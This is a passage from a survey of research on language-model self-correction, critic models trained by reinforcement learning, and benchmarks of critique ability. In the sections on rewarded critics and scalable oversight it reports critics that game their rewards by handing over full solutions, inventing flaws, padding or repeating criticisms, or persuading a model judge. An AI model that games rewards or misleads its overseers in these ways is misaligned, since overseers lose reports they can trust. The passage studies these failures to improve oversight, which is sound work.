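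Preventing models from writing words associated with checking makes little difference to their accuracy in maths. In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"!* (2025), Wang, Feng and colleagues blocked 17 words, including "wait", "but", "check" and "verify". On AIME 2025, QwQ-32B's reasoning became 31% shorter and its accuracy went from 66.7% to 68.0%, while Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 2.2 points. Accuracy fell more on some visual tasks, where one model went from 34.8% to 27.5%.

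But a model can check its work without these words. In an example from Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-32B still rejected an invalid solution to an equation. The experiment shows that much of the visible hesitation is unnecessary, but it doesn't show that checking is unnecessary. When the researchers instead tried to make QwQ-32B skip its reasoning, its accuracy on AIME 2025 fell to 40%, although they also gave it a lower length limit.

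### Changes of mind during training

Some reflections do more than confirm an answer. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) looked for points where a model abandons one approach and tries another. They used DeepSeek's reinforcement learning method to train small models on maths problems, cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour, a puzzle about moving cars out of the way. They tested the models every 50 training steps and had GPT-4o label changes of approach in more than a million reasoning texts. GPT-4o's labels agreed well with human labels.

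Only 6.3% of the texts contained such a change. The table compares accuracy with and without one.

| Model | Task | Texts with a change (%) | Accuracy without (%) | Accuracy with (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Maths | 2.7 | 32.7 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Crosswords | 1.2 | 9.6 | 20.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Rush Hour | 14.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Maths | 1.5 | 66.1 | 28.2 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | Maths | 5.0 | 45.7 | 28.2 |

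For the smallest model, the paper also reports combined accuracy of 2.6% with a change and 16.4% without one. These figures exaggerate the difference because more than four-fifths of the changes came from Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved.

The maths results are more informative, but they don't show that changing course does harm, because models probably change course more often when a problem is hard or an attempt is already failing. Comparing attempts at the same problem reduced the smallest model's deficit from 18 points to 8. That comparison accounts for the problem's difficulty, but not for attempts that were already failing before the model changed course. The advantage in crosswords was not statistically significant after similar adjustments.

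These models also learned little from their training. The smallest went from 31% to 35% in maths, a far smaller improvement than R1-Zero's. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also tested DeepSeek-R1, but it got only about 54% of the problems right when its reasoning contained no change of approach. DeepSeek reports 97.3% for the same set of problems. Something in the set-up must have held the model back, so we can't tell from this result how R1 normally benefits from reconsidering.

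The researchers then forced a second attempt by adding "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." The smallest model's maths accuracy rose by 8.4 points, from 32.2% to 40.6%. It fixed 50,574 wrong answers and broke 23,500 right ones, about 23% of each kind. Accuracy rose because the model had started with about twice as many wrong answers as right ones.

*The Calibration Floor* (2026) points out that a response can count as wrong because a program can't find the answer in it. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from second responses that were easier for the program to read, rather than from corrected reasoning.

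### Correction that leaves no trace

A model's written check of its reasoning may have no effect on its answer. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) describes reasoning in which a model writes out a verification step, ignores it and gives a wrong answer. Conversely, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* that models can give correct answers even when their reasoning contains an uncorrected error.

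In one experiment, researchers inserted a mistake, such as 3 + 4 = 6, at the start of a model's reasoning and let the model continue. In one case, the reasoning carried the mistake through to a conclusion of $20, but the model gave the correct final answer, $18. Three models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs gave correct answers that contradicted their reasoning in this way on 55–78% of school maths problems and 41–59% of harder ones. They openly corrected the mistake on less than 6% of the school problems. Qwen3-4B openly corrected it on 43% of the school problems and 82% of the harder ones.

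Phan and colleagues call this a hidden critique ability, though the models write no critique. They used new problems to check whether the models had memorised the answers, and hid the question to check whether they were solving the problem afresh. The pattern persisted in both tests. A simpler possible explanation is that a model writes out the sum again in its final answer and gets 3 + 4 right this time, without detecting the earlier mistake.

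Silent recovery was also much rarer when the mistakes were the models' own. When their reasoning reached a wrong conclusion, the final answer was right in at most about 11% of cases. An inserted error in simple addition is probably far easier to correct than a mistake the model made because it misunderstood the problem.

The strongest evidence that something inside the model matters comes from changing its internal activity. Phan and colleagues averaged the model's activations while it wrote correct answers after corrupted reasoning, and subtracted the average for correct answers after sound reasoning. This gives a direction v, which they added to the activations h as the model worked:

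h′ = h + αv

With α = 1, Qwen3-4B recovered from inserted mistakes in school maths nearly 90% of the time, up from 77%. With α = −1, the figure fell to just over 50%. Adding v also made all four models about 5 points better at locating errors in other solutions, so its effect extended beyond the inserted mistakes.

The benefit on ordinary problems was small. R1-32B's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 63.3% to 66.7%, a gain of one problem out of 30, and several other scores didn't change. Qwen3-4B gained 5 points on the school problems, but it started at only 57.7%, compared with about 96% on the same problems elsewhere in the paper. The experiment shows that v affects how these models handle errors, but it doesn't show that v explains why reasoning models are so much better at maths.

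### What remains of the 2023 verdict

Huang and colleagues found that models could not correct their own reasoning when a prompt merely told them to try. That finding no longer holds for all language models. SCoRe produced a gain without outside information, and all eight models in *First Try Matters* had more correct answers after reflecting than they had at first.

This ability doesn't necessarily carry over when a model criticizes and revises its answer in a separate loop. The eight models included a version of DeepSeek-R1, yet Self-Refine made R1 less accurate in Wan and colleagues' tests. The tasks were different, so the results are only loosely comparable, but a model may find it easier to check an unfinished solution than to judge a finished one on request.

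SCoRe and R1-Zero also depended on outside information during training, when a program compared the model's answers with known ones or ran its code against tests. No such program exists for a summary or an essay, so these results provide little evidence about self-correction on those tasks.

Huang and colleagues had also asked why a model that can correct an answer doesn't give the right one immediately. After this kind of training, the model often gives the right answer on its first attempt. SCoRe's final accuracy in maths was 11.8 percentage points higher than the original model's first-attempt accuracy, and 7.4 of those points came from better first answers.

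## Critics rewarded when a revision succeeds

OpenAI trained CriticGPT to write critiques that contractors would rate highly. More recent critics are rewarded if another model reads the critique, tries again and gets the answer right. Only the critic is trained, whereas SCoRe trained the model that revised its own answers. This method needs much less human work because nobody has to read the critiques, but the reward no longer depends on whether a critique is true.

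### CTRL

In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to competitive programming problems and called their method CTRL. A generator, fixed during training, writes a program. The critic reads the problem and the program and writes a critique without running any code. The generator then writes a new program, y, whose reward R(y) is 1 if it passes all the tests and 0 otherwise.

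If z stands for one problem and its first program, the critic's objective for that example is

J(z) = Σ_c Q(c | z) Σ_y π(y | z, c) R(y)

Q(c | z) is the probability that the critic writes the critique c, and π(y | z, c) is the probability that the generator then writes the program y. J(z) is therefore the chance that the revised program is right. Suppose the critic writes a vague critique 70% of the time and a specific one 30% of the time. The generator succeeds 10% of the time after the vague critique and 60% of the time after the specific one. J(z) is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.25, and the critic can raise it by writing the specific critique more often.

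The critic writes several critiques of the same program, and each critique is scored by how its reward compares with the others', as in DeepSeek's training of R1-Zero. If the revisions all pass or all fail, the rewards are equal and the critic learns nothing from that example.

The reward depends on whether the generator's revision succeeds and doesn't directly measure whether the critique is true. A false complaint therefore earns the full reward if it happens to prompt a successful rewrite. The critic also gets nothing for pointing out a real flaw if the generator can't act on the critique.

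Few critiques lead to a successful revision at first, so Xie and colleagues started by training the critic through imitation. They ran each program and had the model write a critique using the test results. A program that passed got brief praise, and one that failed completely got advice to start again. The researchers then trained the critic to write the same critiques without seeing the test results.

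The table shows results on CodeContests, a set of difficult programming problems. Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model with 32 billion parameters, was both the generator and the starting point for the critic. All figures are percentages of all the problems in the set.

| Critic | Right after revision | Wrong made right | Right made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (first attempt) | 7.88 | – | – |
| Untrained | 8.36 | 2.30 | 1.82 |
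| After imitation | 8.36 | 3.52 | 3.03 |
| After reinforcement learning | 11.76 | 4.73 | 0.85 |
| The same critic, five rounds | 16.24 | 9.21 | 0.85 |

In one round, the fully trained critic doubled the fix rate of the untrained one, from about 2.5% to 5.1%, and halved the break rate, from 23% to 11%. It did as well as an untrained critic that could see the test results; both reached 11.76%.

Imitation training made the critic much better at telling passing programs from failing ones, but its critiques led to no more correct programs than before. Reinforcement learning then barely changed its verdicts but made its critiques much more useful to the generator. Recognizing that a program is wrong and giving feedback that helps fix it are evidently separate skills, as work on the discriminator-critique gap had suggested.

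*ReCrit* (2026) argues that final correctness is too coarse a reward because it treats correcting a wrong answer and leaving a right one alone as equally good. It gives the largest reward for correcting a wrong answer, a smaller one for keeping a right answer, and the largest penalty for making a right answer wrong. This objection applies less to CTRL, which compares critiques of the same program, so a critique that makes a right answer wrong scores below those that preserve it.

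Xie and colleagues also paired their critic with GPT-4o, a stronger generator than the one it had trained with. On CodeContests, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 20.6% to 23.0% after one round of critique and 25.5% after five, while five rounds of criticising itself did not improve its success rate. They present this as evidence for scalable oversight because a weaker model helped a stronger one, but the evidence is mixed. On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, GPT-4o did better with the untrained critic (35.4%) than with the trained one (33.4%), and on a set of easier problems the trained critic made almost no difference.

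### Advice in the middle of a task

A critic can also intervene before an answer is finished. In *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (October 2026), Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues presented Caddie, a critic for agents that search for information or act in a simulated environment. During training, they stop the agent at a random step and have the critic write 16 critiques of its progress so far. The agent continues from that point separately with each critique, and each critique is rewarded according to whether the agent eventually succeeds. The critic gets no example critiques to imitate. In use, the agent decides when to ask for advice, up to three times per task.

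The main test was MuSiQue, a set of questions that require two to four facts from different passages. Both the critic and the agent were copies of Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The agent answered 21.56% of the questions correctly without a critic, 23.25% with an untrained critic and 46.88% with the trained one. The score rose only to 29.13% when the researchers prompted Kimi K3, a larger model, to act as the critic.

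The advice also helped models that were not used in the training. With the small critic, Kimi K3's own score on MuSiQue rose from 38.6% to 51.0%, and two other Qwen models gained 9 and 13 points. When the three models had to search Wikipedia instead of 20 supplied passages, they gained only 0.8 to 6.2 points.

On customer-service and web-research tasks, two critics trained on MuSiQue raised the average success rate in 11 of 12 comparisons, though many of these gains were within the margin of error. In the other comparison, a model's success rate on web research fell from 48.8% to 44.5%. The small agent tended to stop searching too early, and a larger one often kept searching after it had found the answer, so the researchers suggest that different agents need different advice.

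Training the agent directly provides some of the same benefit as the critic. When Polezhaev and colleagues trained the small agent on MuSiQue, it reached 49.7% without a critic, and the original critic added only 2 points. A new critic trained alongside the improved agent added 13.9 points. So a critic can still help after ordinary training has stopped producing gains, but it may have to learn the agent's remaining weaknesses.

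### Critics that hand over the solution

When Polezhaev and colleagues tried the same training on mathematics, they found a serious problem. After a few hundred steps, the critic increasingly wrote out solutions that the other model could simply follow.

The reward encourages this. Suppose that after a good hint the other model solves a problem six times out of ten. The hint earns 0.6 on average. A complete and correct solution that the model copies earns 1, which no hint can beat. A wrong solution earns 0, so writing one out pays off whenever the critic's chance of solving the problem exceeds the other model's chance of solving it with a hint. If the model always copies, the critic's objective becomes

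J = E[r_sol],

the expected correctness of the critic's own solutions. The critic has then become a second solver, and the experiment measures how well it solves problems, not how well it criticises.

A person who reads such a "critique" gets a rival answer to evaluate instead of a stated flaw to check.

Copying is still possible in tasks that need several steps, though it is harder because the critic can't supply facts that the agent hasn't looked up yet. The critic's instructions for MuSiQue told it not to answer the question, but in one published example from web research, it tells the agent to return a particular paper title as the final answer, without saying what is wrong. The agent had already found the title, so the useful part of the advice was to stop searching. In an example from customer service, the critic also doesn't say what is wrong and only tells the agent to call a named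 function with a particular item number.

CTRL's programming problems are also self-contained, so the same incentive exists there. Programs revised using its critiques were less similar to the originals than programs revised using the generator's own critiques (an average similarity of 0.31, compared with 0.48). This could be because the critic identified deeper faults or because it described a different solution.

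One possible remedy comes from a neighbouring problem. In *One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (2026), a model learns to rewrite questions so that another model answers them better, which also tempts it to slip in the answer. Its reward is

R = R_acc − λR_leak

R_acc is 1 if the other model answers correctly. R_leak is 1 if a third model can predict the correct answer more easily from the rewritten question than from the original, by more than a set threshold. λ sets the size of the penalty. Applying this to critics would take some care because a legitimate critique also makes the correct answer more predictable. For example, saying that the third digit of a sum is wrong rules out many answers.

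### A weak critic for a stronger model

Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, deliberately use a critic that is worse at the task than the model it criticises. They argue that a weak supervisor who can't solve a problem or judge an answer may still be able to point out a missing condition or a case worth checking. The stronger model can then use its own knowledge to revise the answer.

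The first test involved no training. A model with 3.8 billion parameters criticised answers by one with 14 billion on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as a word limit. With 16 attempts per question, the larger model got at least one right on 77.8% of questions without critiques and 90.8% when it revised each answer using a critique.

Much of that gain didn't depend on a critique of the particular answer. When the researchers picked one critique at random for each question and used it for all 16 answers, the figure was still 88.5%. It was 88.0% when they instead picked a critique that had made the model change a right answer to a wrong one, where such a critique existed. The researchers didn't test revision without a critique, so a second attempt may account for much of the improvement. The quality of the critique mattered more on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult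 science questions. Scores there were 83.8% without critiques, 90.4% with a critique of each answer, and 83.3% with the harmful critiques.

Jin and colleagues then used critiques to train the stronger model. In each round, the model answers every question eight times, the weak critic comments on each answer, and the model revises. A critique must pass two filters:

keep = r_out × r_rub

The outcome filter, r_out, is 1 if the revised answer is correct. The rubric filter, r_rub, is 1 if the critique is relevant and useful as guidance. Jin and colleagues added the rubric filter because a vague or irrelevant critique can precede a correct revision without causing it. The outcome filter doesn't require the original answer to be wrong, so a critique can also pass it because the model kept an answer that was already right.

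Finally, the model learns to behave without the critique as it would with it. For each word fragment of its original answer, training moves its predictions towards those it makes when given the critique. Average accuracy on IFEval rose from 61.6% to 68.7% and stayed there. On 121 science questions, it rose from 38.2% to 42.7% at the best point in training but fell to 39.3% by the end. The researchers chose the best point using the same questions, so the lower figure is the safer estimate.

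Jin and colleagues call this scalable oversight, although no person reads the critiques. The weak model stands in for a human supervisor, and the experiment tests whether a supervisor who knows less than the model can still improve it. This is a reasonable thing to study and a common design in oversight research. But the outcome filter, rather than the weak critic, determines what counts as an improvement, and it needs a way to check whether the revised answer is correct. Real oversight would have to work without such a check, and where one exists, it could be used to train the strong model directly. The method also doesn't give anyone a better basis for accepting or rejecting an answer.

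### Checking whether the criticism is true

Rewarding a critic for correct verdicts doesn't guarantee true critiques either. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, ran into this when they trained a verifier for mathematical proofs at DeepSeek. The verifier lists the problems in a proof and gives it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. Its reward at first depended on how close that score, s′, came to a mathematician's score, s:

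R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

Suppose a mathematician scores a proof 0.5 because it skips a case. A verifier that also scores it 0.5, but wrongly reports a division by zero, still earns the full reward.

Shao and colleagues therefore had mathematicians grade the verifier's criticisms as well, and used these grades to train a meta-verifier. It checks whether the reported problems exist and whether they justify the score. The verifier's reward became

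R_V = R_format × R_score × R_meta

where R_format is 1 if the response has the required form and R_meta is the meta-verifier's grade. Because the terms multiply, an invented flaw now costs the verifier its reward even when its score for the proof is right.

The average grade of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores for proofs remained as accurate as before. The meta-verifier assigned those grades, and the verifier had been trained to earn high grades from it, so the true improvement may be smaller. A test that measured only the accuracy of the proof scores would have found no difference between the two versions of the verifier.

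The verifier's scores then served as the reward for a prover, the model that writes the proofs. Shao and colleagues had noticed that a model asked to write a proof and assess it in one go tended to call it correct, even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. They therefore rewarded the prover for its self-assessment too:

R = 0.76 R_Y + 0.24 R_Z

R_Y is the verifier's score for the proof. R_Z is the accuracy of the prover's own score multiplied by the meta-verifier's grade for its self-criticism. A prover that submits a worthless proof and correctly explains what is wrong with it gets a reward of 0.24, while one that calls the same proof perfect gets 0.

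In the last two rounds of training, the double check replaced all human labels. The verifier analysed each proof many times, and a reported flaw counted only if most of the meta-verifier's assessments confirmed it. DeepSeek reports that these labels agreed well with expert judgement. Like critiques written for people, this method relies on flaws being easier to confirm than to find.

With a great deal of computation per problem, the finished system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, according to the experts who marked its proofs. That result doesn't show how much the second check contributed.

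For general questions, where flaws are usually less definite than in proofs, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, use human-written critiques as their standard. They train a model to compare two answers, criticise them and pick the better one. With only two options, the model will often be right by luck, and rewarding the right choice then reinforces the accompanying critique even if it is poor.

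Only 12,000 of their 60,000 training comparisons came with a human critique. From these, a second model learns to list the key points that a good critique of any given pair should make. A third model then checks how many of the points a critique gets right (m), leaves out (u) or gets wrong (e), which gives a score of

q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

A critique that gets three points right, misses one and misstates one scores 6/9, or about 0.67. The critic receives this score as a bonus only if it also chose the better answer.

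Li and colleagues measured how often a correct choice came with an unreliable critique, meaning one that agreed with at most half of the human critique's core argument. This happened in 17.1% of cases with the bonus and 25.8% without it. GPT-5.5 made these judgements, not people, and a critique that differs from the human one may still be true. The score also counts only the listed points, so it doesn't penalize a critic for inventing a flaw that isn't on the list.

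Rewarding critiques for resembling human ones can go wrong in cruder ways. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that critics rewarded for covering the points in human critiques learned to write far too many criticisms. When the reward also penalised irrelevant criticisms, the critics eventually learned to repeat the same one over and over.

### Could a person check these critiques?

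A critique that helps a model may also help a person, because both benefit from knowing where the fault is and why it matters. Li and colleagues provide modest support for this. Their critiques agreed with human critiques more often than those of rival methods did, and led to larger improvements when two other models used them to revise answers.

But rewarding critics for successful revisions doesn't favor critiques that people can check. A critic can earn the reward by writing "start again with a different method" if that works, though a reader learns nothing from it about what was wrong. It can earn just as much by supplying a finished solution. Critiques that lead to successful revisions and critiques that people can check are therefore likely to overlap less as critics get better at solving the problems themselves, unless the reward includes something like DeepSeek's second check.

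A more direct approach is to reward the critic for helping a judge. In one experiment in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a critic was rewarded for convincing a judge of the correct verdict on another model's answer. The critic improved slowly, which the researchers took as a sign that the judge was hard to convince. The judge was a language model, and the researchers didn't study the critiques in detail, so it is unclear whether the critic learned to explain flaws better or only to persuade that judge.

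A trial with people is still needed to show whether critics trained this way help them judge answers. Xie, Polezhaev, Jin and their colleagues all measured critiques by the answers that followed. DeepSeek's mathematicians graded criticisms to produce training data, not to find out whether the criticisms helped them judge a proof. A trial could give reviewers a set of programs, some with known bugs, along with critiques from the same critic before and after this kind of training. It would record separately how often the reviewers caught faulty programs and how often they rejected sound ones. Giving the same critiques to a model for revision would show whether those that produced the best programs also led people to the right verdict.

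## Benchmarks of critique ability

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so researchers mostly compare critics on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions and answers with known mistakes. A benchmark can score whether the critic's verdict that an answer is right or wrong is correct, whether the flaw it describes is the real one, and whether a revision based on the critique is right.

A critic can do well on one of these and badly on another. *Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2023) includes a problem about razors that come four to a pack and cost $4 a pack. The shop gives away a second pack with each one sold, and Heather has a $2 coupon. If she takes home two packs, how much does each razor cost? PaLM 2 calculated that she pays 2 × $4 − $2 = $6 for eight razors, or 75 cents each. The second pack is free, so she pays $4 − $2 = $2, or 25 cents a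 razor.

A critic might write, "The coupon applies to each pack, so she pays $4 and each razor costs 50 cents. The answer is incorrect." The verdict is right, but the critic has made up the flaw, and anyone who follows the critique gets another wrong answer. A second critic might claim that 6 divided by 8 isn't 0.75, then solve the problem from scratch and get 25 cents. It would earn full marks for its verdict and its revision, even though its only criticism was false.

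### Scoring the verdict

Luo and colleagues had the critic explain any flaws in an answer and then judge whether it was correct, but they scored only the verdict. They assumed that a correct verdict usually follows from sound analysis. Their benchmark has about 3,000 answers by PaLM 2 models, split equally between school maths, short Python programs and questions about common misconceptions. They started with 780,000 answers and chose wrong ones likely to fool a critic, such as the most frequent wrong answer to a question or a program that passed most of its tests.

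Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *CriticBench*, made the same choice for a larger set of tasks. They collected about 3,800 answers from 15 datasets covering maths, common sense, symbolic puzzles, code and algorithmic tasks such as counting objects. The score combines precision P and recall R for the answers that the critic calls wrong:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

With worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4 scored 86.0 out of 100 and GPT-3.5 scored 59.9, while random guessing would score 50.8. But about 51.6% of the answers in the benchmark are wrong, so a critic that called every answer wrong would have a precision of 0.516 and a recall of 1, giving it a score of 68.1. Among models given worked examples, only GPT-4 scored higher than that.

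In *RealCritic*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) had people check how well the verdicts in *CriticBench* reflect the quality of the critiques. The verdict was right for 81.3% of the critiques, but people judged about a third of the critiques to be poor. The verdict was not a useful indicator of quality in this sample, since the poor critiques had the right verdict slightly more often than the good ones (86% against 79%).

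Model judges have the same problem. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), reviewers read a weak judge's reasoning in cases where it had correctly rejected a wrong answer. They called 30–75% of these rejections "lucky" because the reasoning didn't justify them.

### Finding the faulty step

A stricter test is whether the critic can locate the mistake. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 step-by-step solutions to maths problems, most of them at competition level. The critic must name the earliest wrong step or say that there is none. Later steps don't count because it is debatable whether a step is wrong when it follows correctly from a wrong number.

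One problem asks for a whole number n between 0 and 180 such that cos n° = cos 568°. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208°, then claims that cos θ = cos(180° − θ) and arrives at 28. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early open reasoning model, tested the claim on an angle of 30° and found that the two sides had opposite signs. It named the right step. (The answer is 152.)

*ProcessBench* also uses an F1 score, but a different one:

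F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

Here a is the share of flawed solutions for which the critic correctly identifies the faulty step, and b is the share of correct solutions that it accepts. A critic that flags every solution has b = 0 and scores zero. In 2024, o1-mini scored 87.9, QwQ-32B-Preview 71.5 and GPT-4o 61.9. Those models are now outdated, but the scoring rule is still good.

People with doctoral-level training in mathematics marked the errors, using the reference solutions. Even so, Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly because no three of up to five annotators agreed. Discarding these makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it probably also removes many of the cases that people find hardest to judge, which matter most for scalable oversight.

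The annotators also found faulty steps in some solutions with the right final answer, including 3.5% of such solutions to school problems and 51.8% of those to the hardest competition problems. If a benchmark grades solutions only by their final answers, a critic will lose marks for finding one of these errors.

Current models still have trouble locating errors in long tasks. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) gave six models records of agents' work and asked where each run went wrong. On software engineering, GPT-5.5 named the exact step in 21.9% of cases and came within three steps of it in 48.7%. Two large open models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.5-397B, found the exact step in 17.9% and 19.1%. Errors were harder to locate in longer runs. A critique that is a few steps off may still help a reviewer by narrowing the search.

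When nobody asks a model to look for a flaw, noticing it can be harder than locating it or dealing with it. *RPCBench* tests models on recommendation requests with a faulty premise and scores these three steps separately. GPT-5.5 raised the problem in only 59.6% of cases. When it did, it scored 0.92 out of 1 for locating the problem and 0.83 for dealing with it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had similar results. The flaws are in users' requests, so the scores may not apply to models that critique answers.

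### Grading the critique itself

An essay or a translation usually has no single faulty step for a critique to identify, so a grader, now usually a model, has to read the critique and score it.

*CriticEval* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests critique ability on nine kinds of task: translation, chat, question answering, summaries, harmless replies, and two versions each of maths and coding. Its 3,608 test items cover critiques of one answer, comparisons of two answers, revisions, and ratings of other critiques. GPT-4 grades each written critique from 1 to 10 by comparing it with a reference critique, which counts as an 8.

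GPT-4's ratings of critiques had a correlation of 0.66 with human ratings when it was given a reference, and 0.47 when it wasn't. The corresponding figure for people was 0.79. But GPT-4 had also drafted the references, which people then corrected, and GPT-4-turbo came first among the critics with an average score of 7.84. The next best in the main results scored 6.03. GPT-4-turbo was probably the best critic at the time, but it's hard to know how much of its lead came from writing in a style similar to GPT-4's.

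A more recent method breaks the critique into separate claims. In their evaluation of *EnGRICH*, Li and colleagues had GPT-5.5 turn human feedback into a checklist of three to seven points and match the critic's claims against it. The score is

F1 = 2M / (a + h)

where M measures how much of the two lists matches, a is the number of claims in the critique and h is the number of points on the checklist. If a critique makes eight claims and three of them fully match a four-point checklist, it scores 6/12, or 0.5. Padding a critique with extra complaints therefore lowers its score. Unfortunately, so does a real flaw that the person missed, which is exactly what people want a critic to find.

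Simple similarity measures are worse tests of critique ability. *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (2026) compared aesthetic critiques by nine models with critiques by people. On two of four similarity measures, every model agreed with people more than people agreed with each other, but no model did on the other two. The paper argues that the favourable results are an artefact of the measures, one of which mostly detects whether two texts share a topic.

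### Scoring the revision

In *RealCritic*, Tang and colleagues have a model read a question and an answer, write a critique, and then write a corrected answer. They grade only the corrected answer. The benchmark has 2,093 answers to questions from five maths datasets and three multiple-choice datasets. About half of the answers are right, so a model that changed nothing would score roughly 50%.

This approach has the same loophole as rewarding critics for successful revisions, because the model can ignore the original answer and solve the problem itself. Tang and colleagues adjusted their prompt and added a check to discourage this, but a critique can address the original answer without contributing to the new one.

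*Reasoning Jury* (2026) has a better control. A panel of models lists the defects in a solution, and the model that wrote the solution tries again. It sees either the full list, with an explanation and a severity for each defect, or only which steps the panel flagged. Both give the same locations, so any difference in results must come from the rest of the critique. Models did better with the full list. They also changed fewer correct answers to wrong ones, 18 of the 505 that the panel had flagged.

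### Size, training and subject

Larger models are generally better critics. On *ProcessBench*, Qwen2.5 scored 32.6 with 7 billion parameters and 61.2 with 72 billion, while Llama 3.1 scored 5.1 with 8 billion and 52.7 with 70 billion. Luo and colleagues earlier found that only the largest PaLM 2 model clearly beat guessing on maths and misconceptions, and they suggested that critique ability might emerge only at a certain scale.

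Training can matter more than size. QwQ-32B-Preview beat the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on *ProcessBench* with less than half as many parameters. In *CriticEval*, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on critiques slightly outscored the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. *MMPCBench*, which tests whether models point out flaws in a user's text and images, also found that a model's family mattered more than its size.

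Part of the remaining difference may come from the prompt. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found that small open models missed errors more often than frontier models, by 13.3 percentage points on average, but raised false alarms at about the same rate. One strict prompt brought missed errors close to zero for most models. The datasets didn't record where the errors were, so the researchers couldn't tell whether these models had found them or simply rejected nearly everything. They then used a set of 140 faulty and 60 sound proofs with the errors marked. Together, 12 prompts got GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, to find all but three of the errors, though no single prompt did. Models both marked the errors in the proofs and judged whether the errors GPT-OSS-120B reported matched them.

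The hardest subjects to critique differ between benchmarks. In *CriticEval*, critiques averaged 4.9 out of 10 on the five language tasks and 3.2 on maths and code. Lin and colleagues found that models were better at judging answers to maths and code problems than at writing them, and did worst on tasks that depend on small details, such as counting. Luo and colleagues found that models could barely judge code, with their best pre-trained model judging 54% of the programs correctly. The choice of programs probably explains much of this, because a program that fails only in a rare case is hard to fault without running it.

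The scores for open-ended tasks are the highest but also the least trustworthy. A critic can make many reasonable remarks about a summary, while a program may have one bug that the critic either finds or misses. Models are also especially poor at judging critiques of open-ended work. When the models in *CriticEval* rated other critiques, their ratings had an average correlation with human ratings of 0.23 for maths and code but only 0.03 for the language tasks, although GPT-4, the official grader, did far better than average.

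Good answers are harder to criticise in every subject. Human annotators classed 9% of the errors in *CriticEval*'s worst answers as subtle, compared with 48% in its best, and critiques of the best answers got lower marks. A critic's score on older models' answers may therefore overstate how well it would do on newer models' answers.

### A model's own answers

Several benchmarks suggest that models are worse at criticising their own answers than those of other models. Luo and colleagues found that large models were good at judging small models' answers but had difficulty judging their own. On questions about misconceptions, PaLM 2 models of every size judged their own answers about as accurately as random guessing, probably because the misconception that produced a wrong answer also affects the check. Lin and colleagues found that some weaker models judged a stronger model's answers at least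 as well as the stronger model did.

*RealCritic* tested both cases with the same scoring. The table shows the average percentage of right answers over its eight tasks.

| Model | Own first answers | After criticising own answers | After criticising others' answers (50% right at first) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.0 | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| Mistral Large | 58.9 | 57.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.0 | 61.0 | 57.2 |
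| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 67.6 | 62.5 | 58.7 |
| GPT-4o | 58.6 | 54.1 | 55.1 |
| o1-mini | 59.3 | 62.6 | 65.6 |

Every model improved other models' answers, and all but o1-mini made their own worse. But this isn't a fair comparison, because on the easier tasks the models had much less room to improve their own answers than other models' answers. GPT-4o got 94.9% of the school maths problems right at first, so it could gain at most 5.1 points on its own answers, compared with up to 50 on other models' answers. A fair test would give a critic its own answers and equally good answers from other models to the same questions.

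o1-mini's improvement is also doubtful. It got only 68% of the questions right at first on ARC, a set of school science questions where every other model scored at least 86%, and only half as many as the others on college maths. Something in the set-up probably lowered those first scores. On the other six tasks, criticising its own answers cost it 2.9 points on average.

### Planted errors

Labelling natural errors takes experts a long time, so many benchmarks insert errors instead, as OpenAI did with bugs for CriticGPT. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) tests a tool that checks models' reasoning about security holes. Nobody had labelled the natural errors in such reasoning, so the researchers inserted known errors into sound reasoning and counted how many the tool caught.

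Artificial errors can look different from real ones. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) examined ALFAgent, a benchmark of agents' mistakes in household tasks. In all 53 cases of an agent repeating itself, the wording of the reasoning at the faulty step nearly gives the error away. Most of them begin "Repetitive loop". Seven begin "No prior actions to repeat", and in those the supposed repetition is the agent's first action, so it can't be a repetition. Surprisingly, model judges did worse on the repetition cases than on the others, so they weren't exploiting the wording. The labels are still a poor guide to how well a judge would spot a real loop.

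*FindTheFlaws* (2025) uses expert annotation, which is more expensive, and includes solutions both with and without flaws. It was designed for research on scalable oversight, where a critic's mistakes matter as much as the flaws it finds.

### Scores and usefulness

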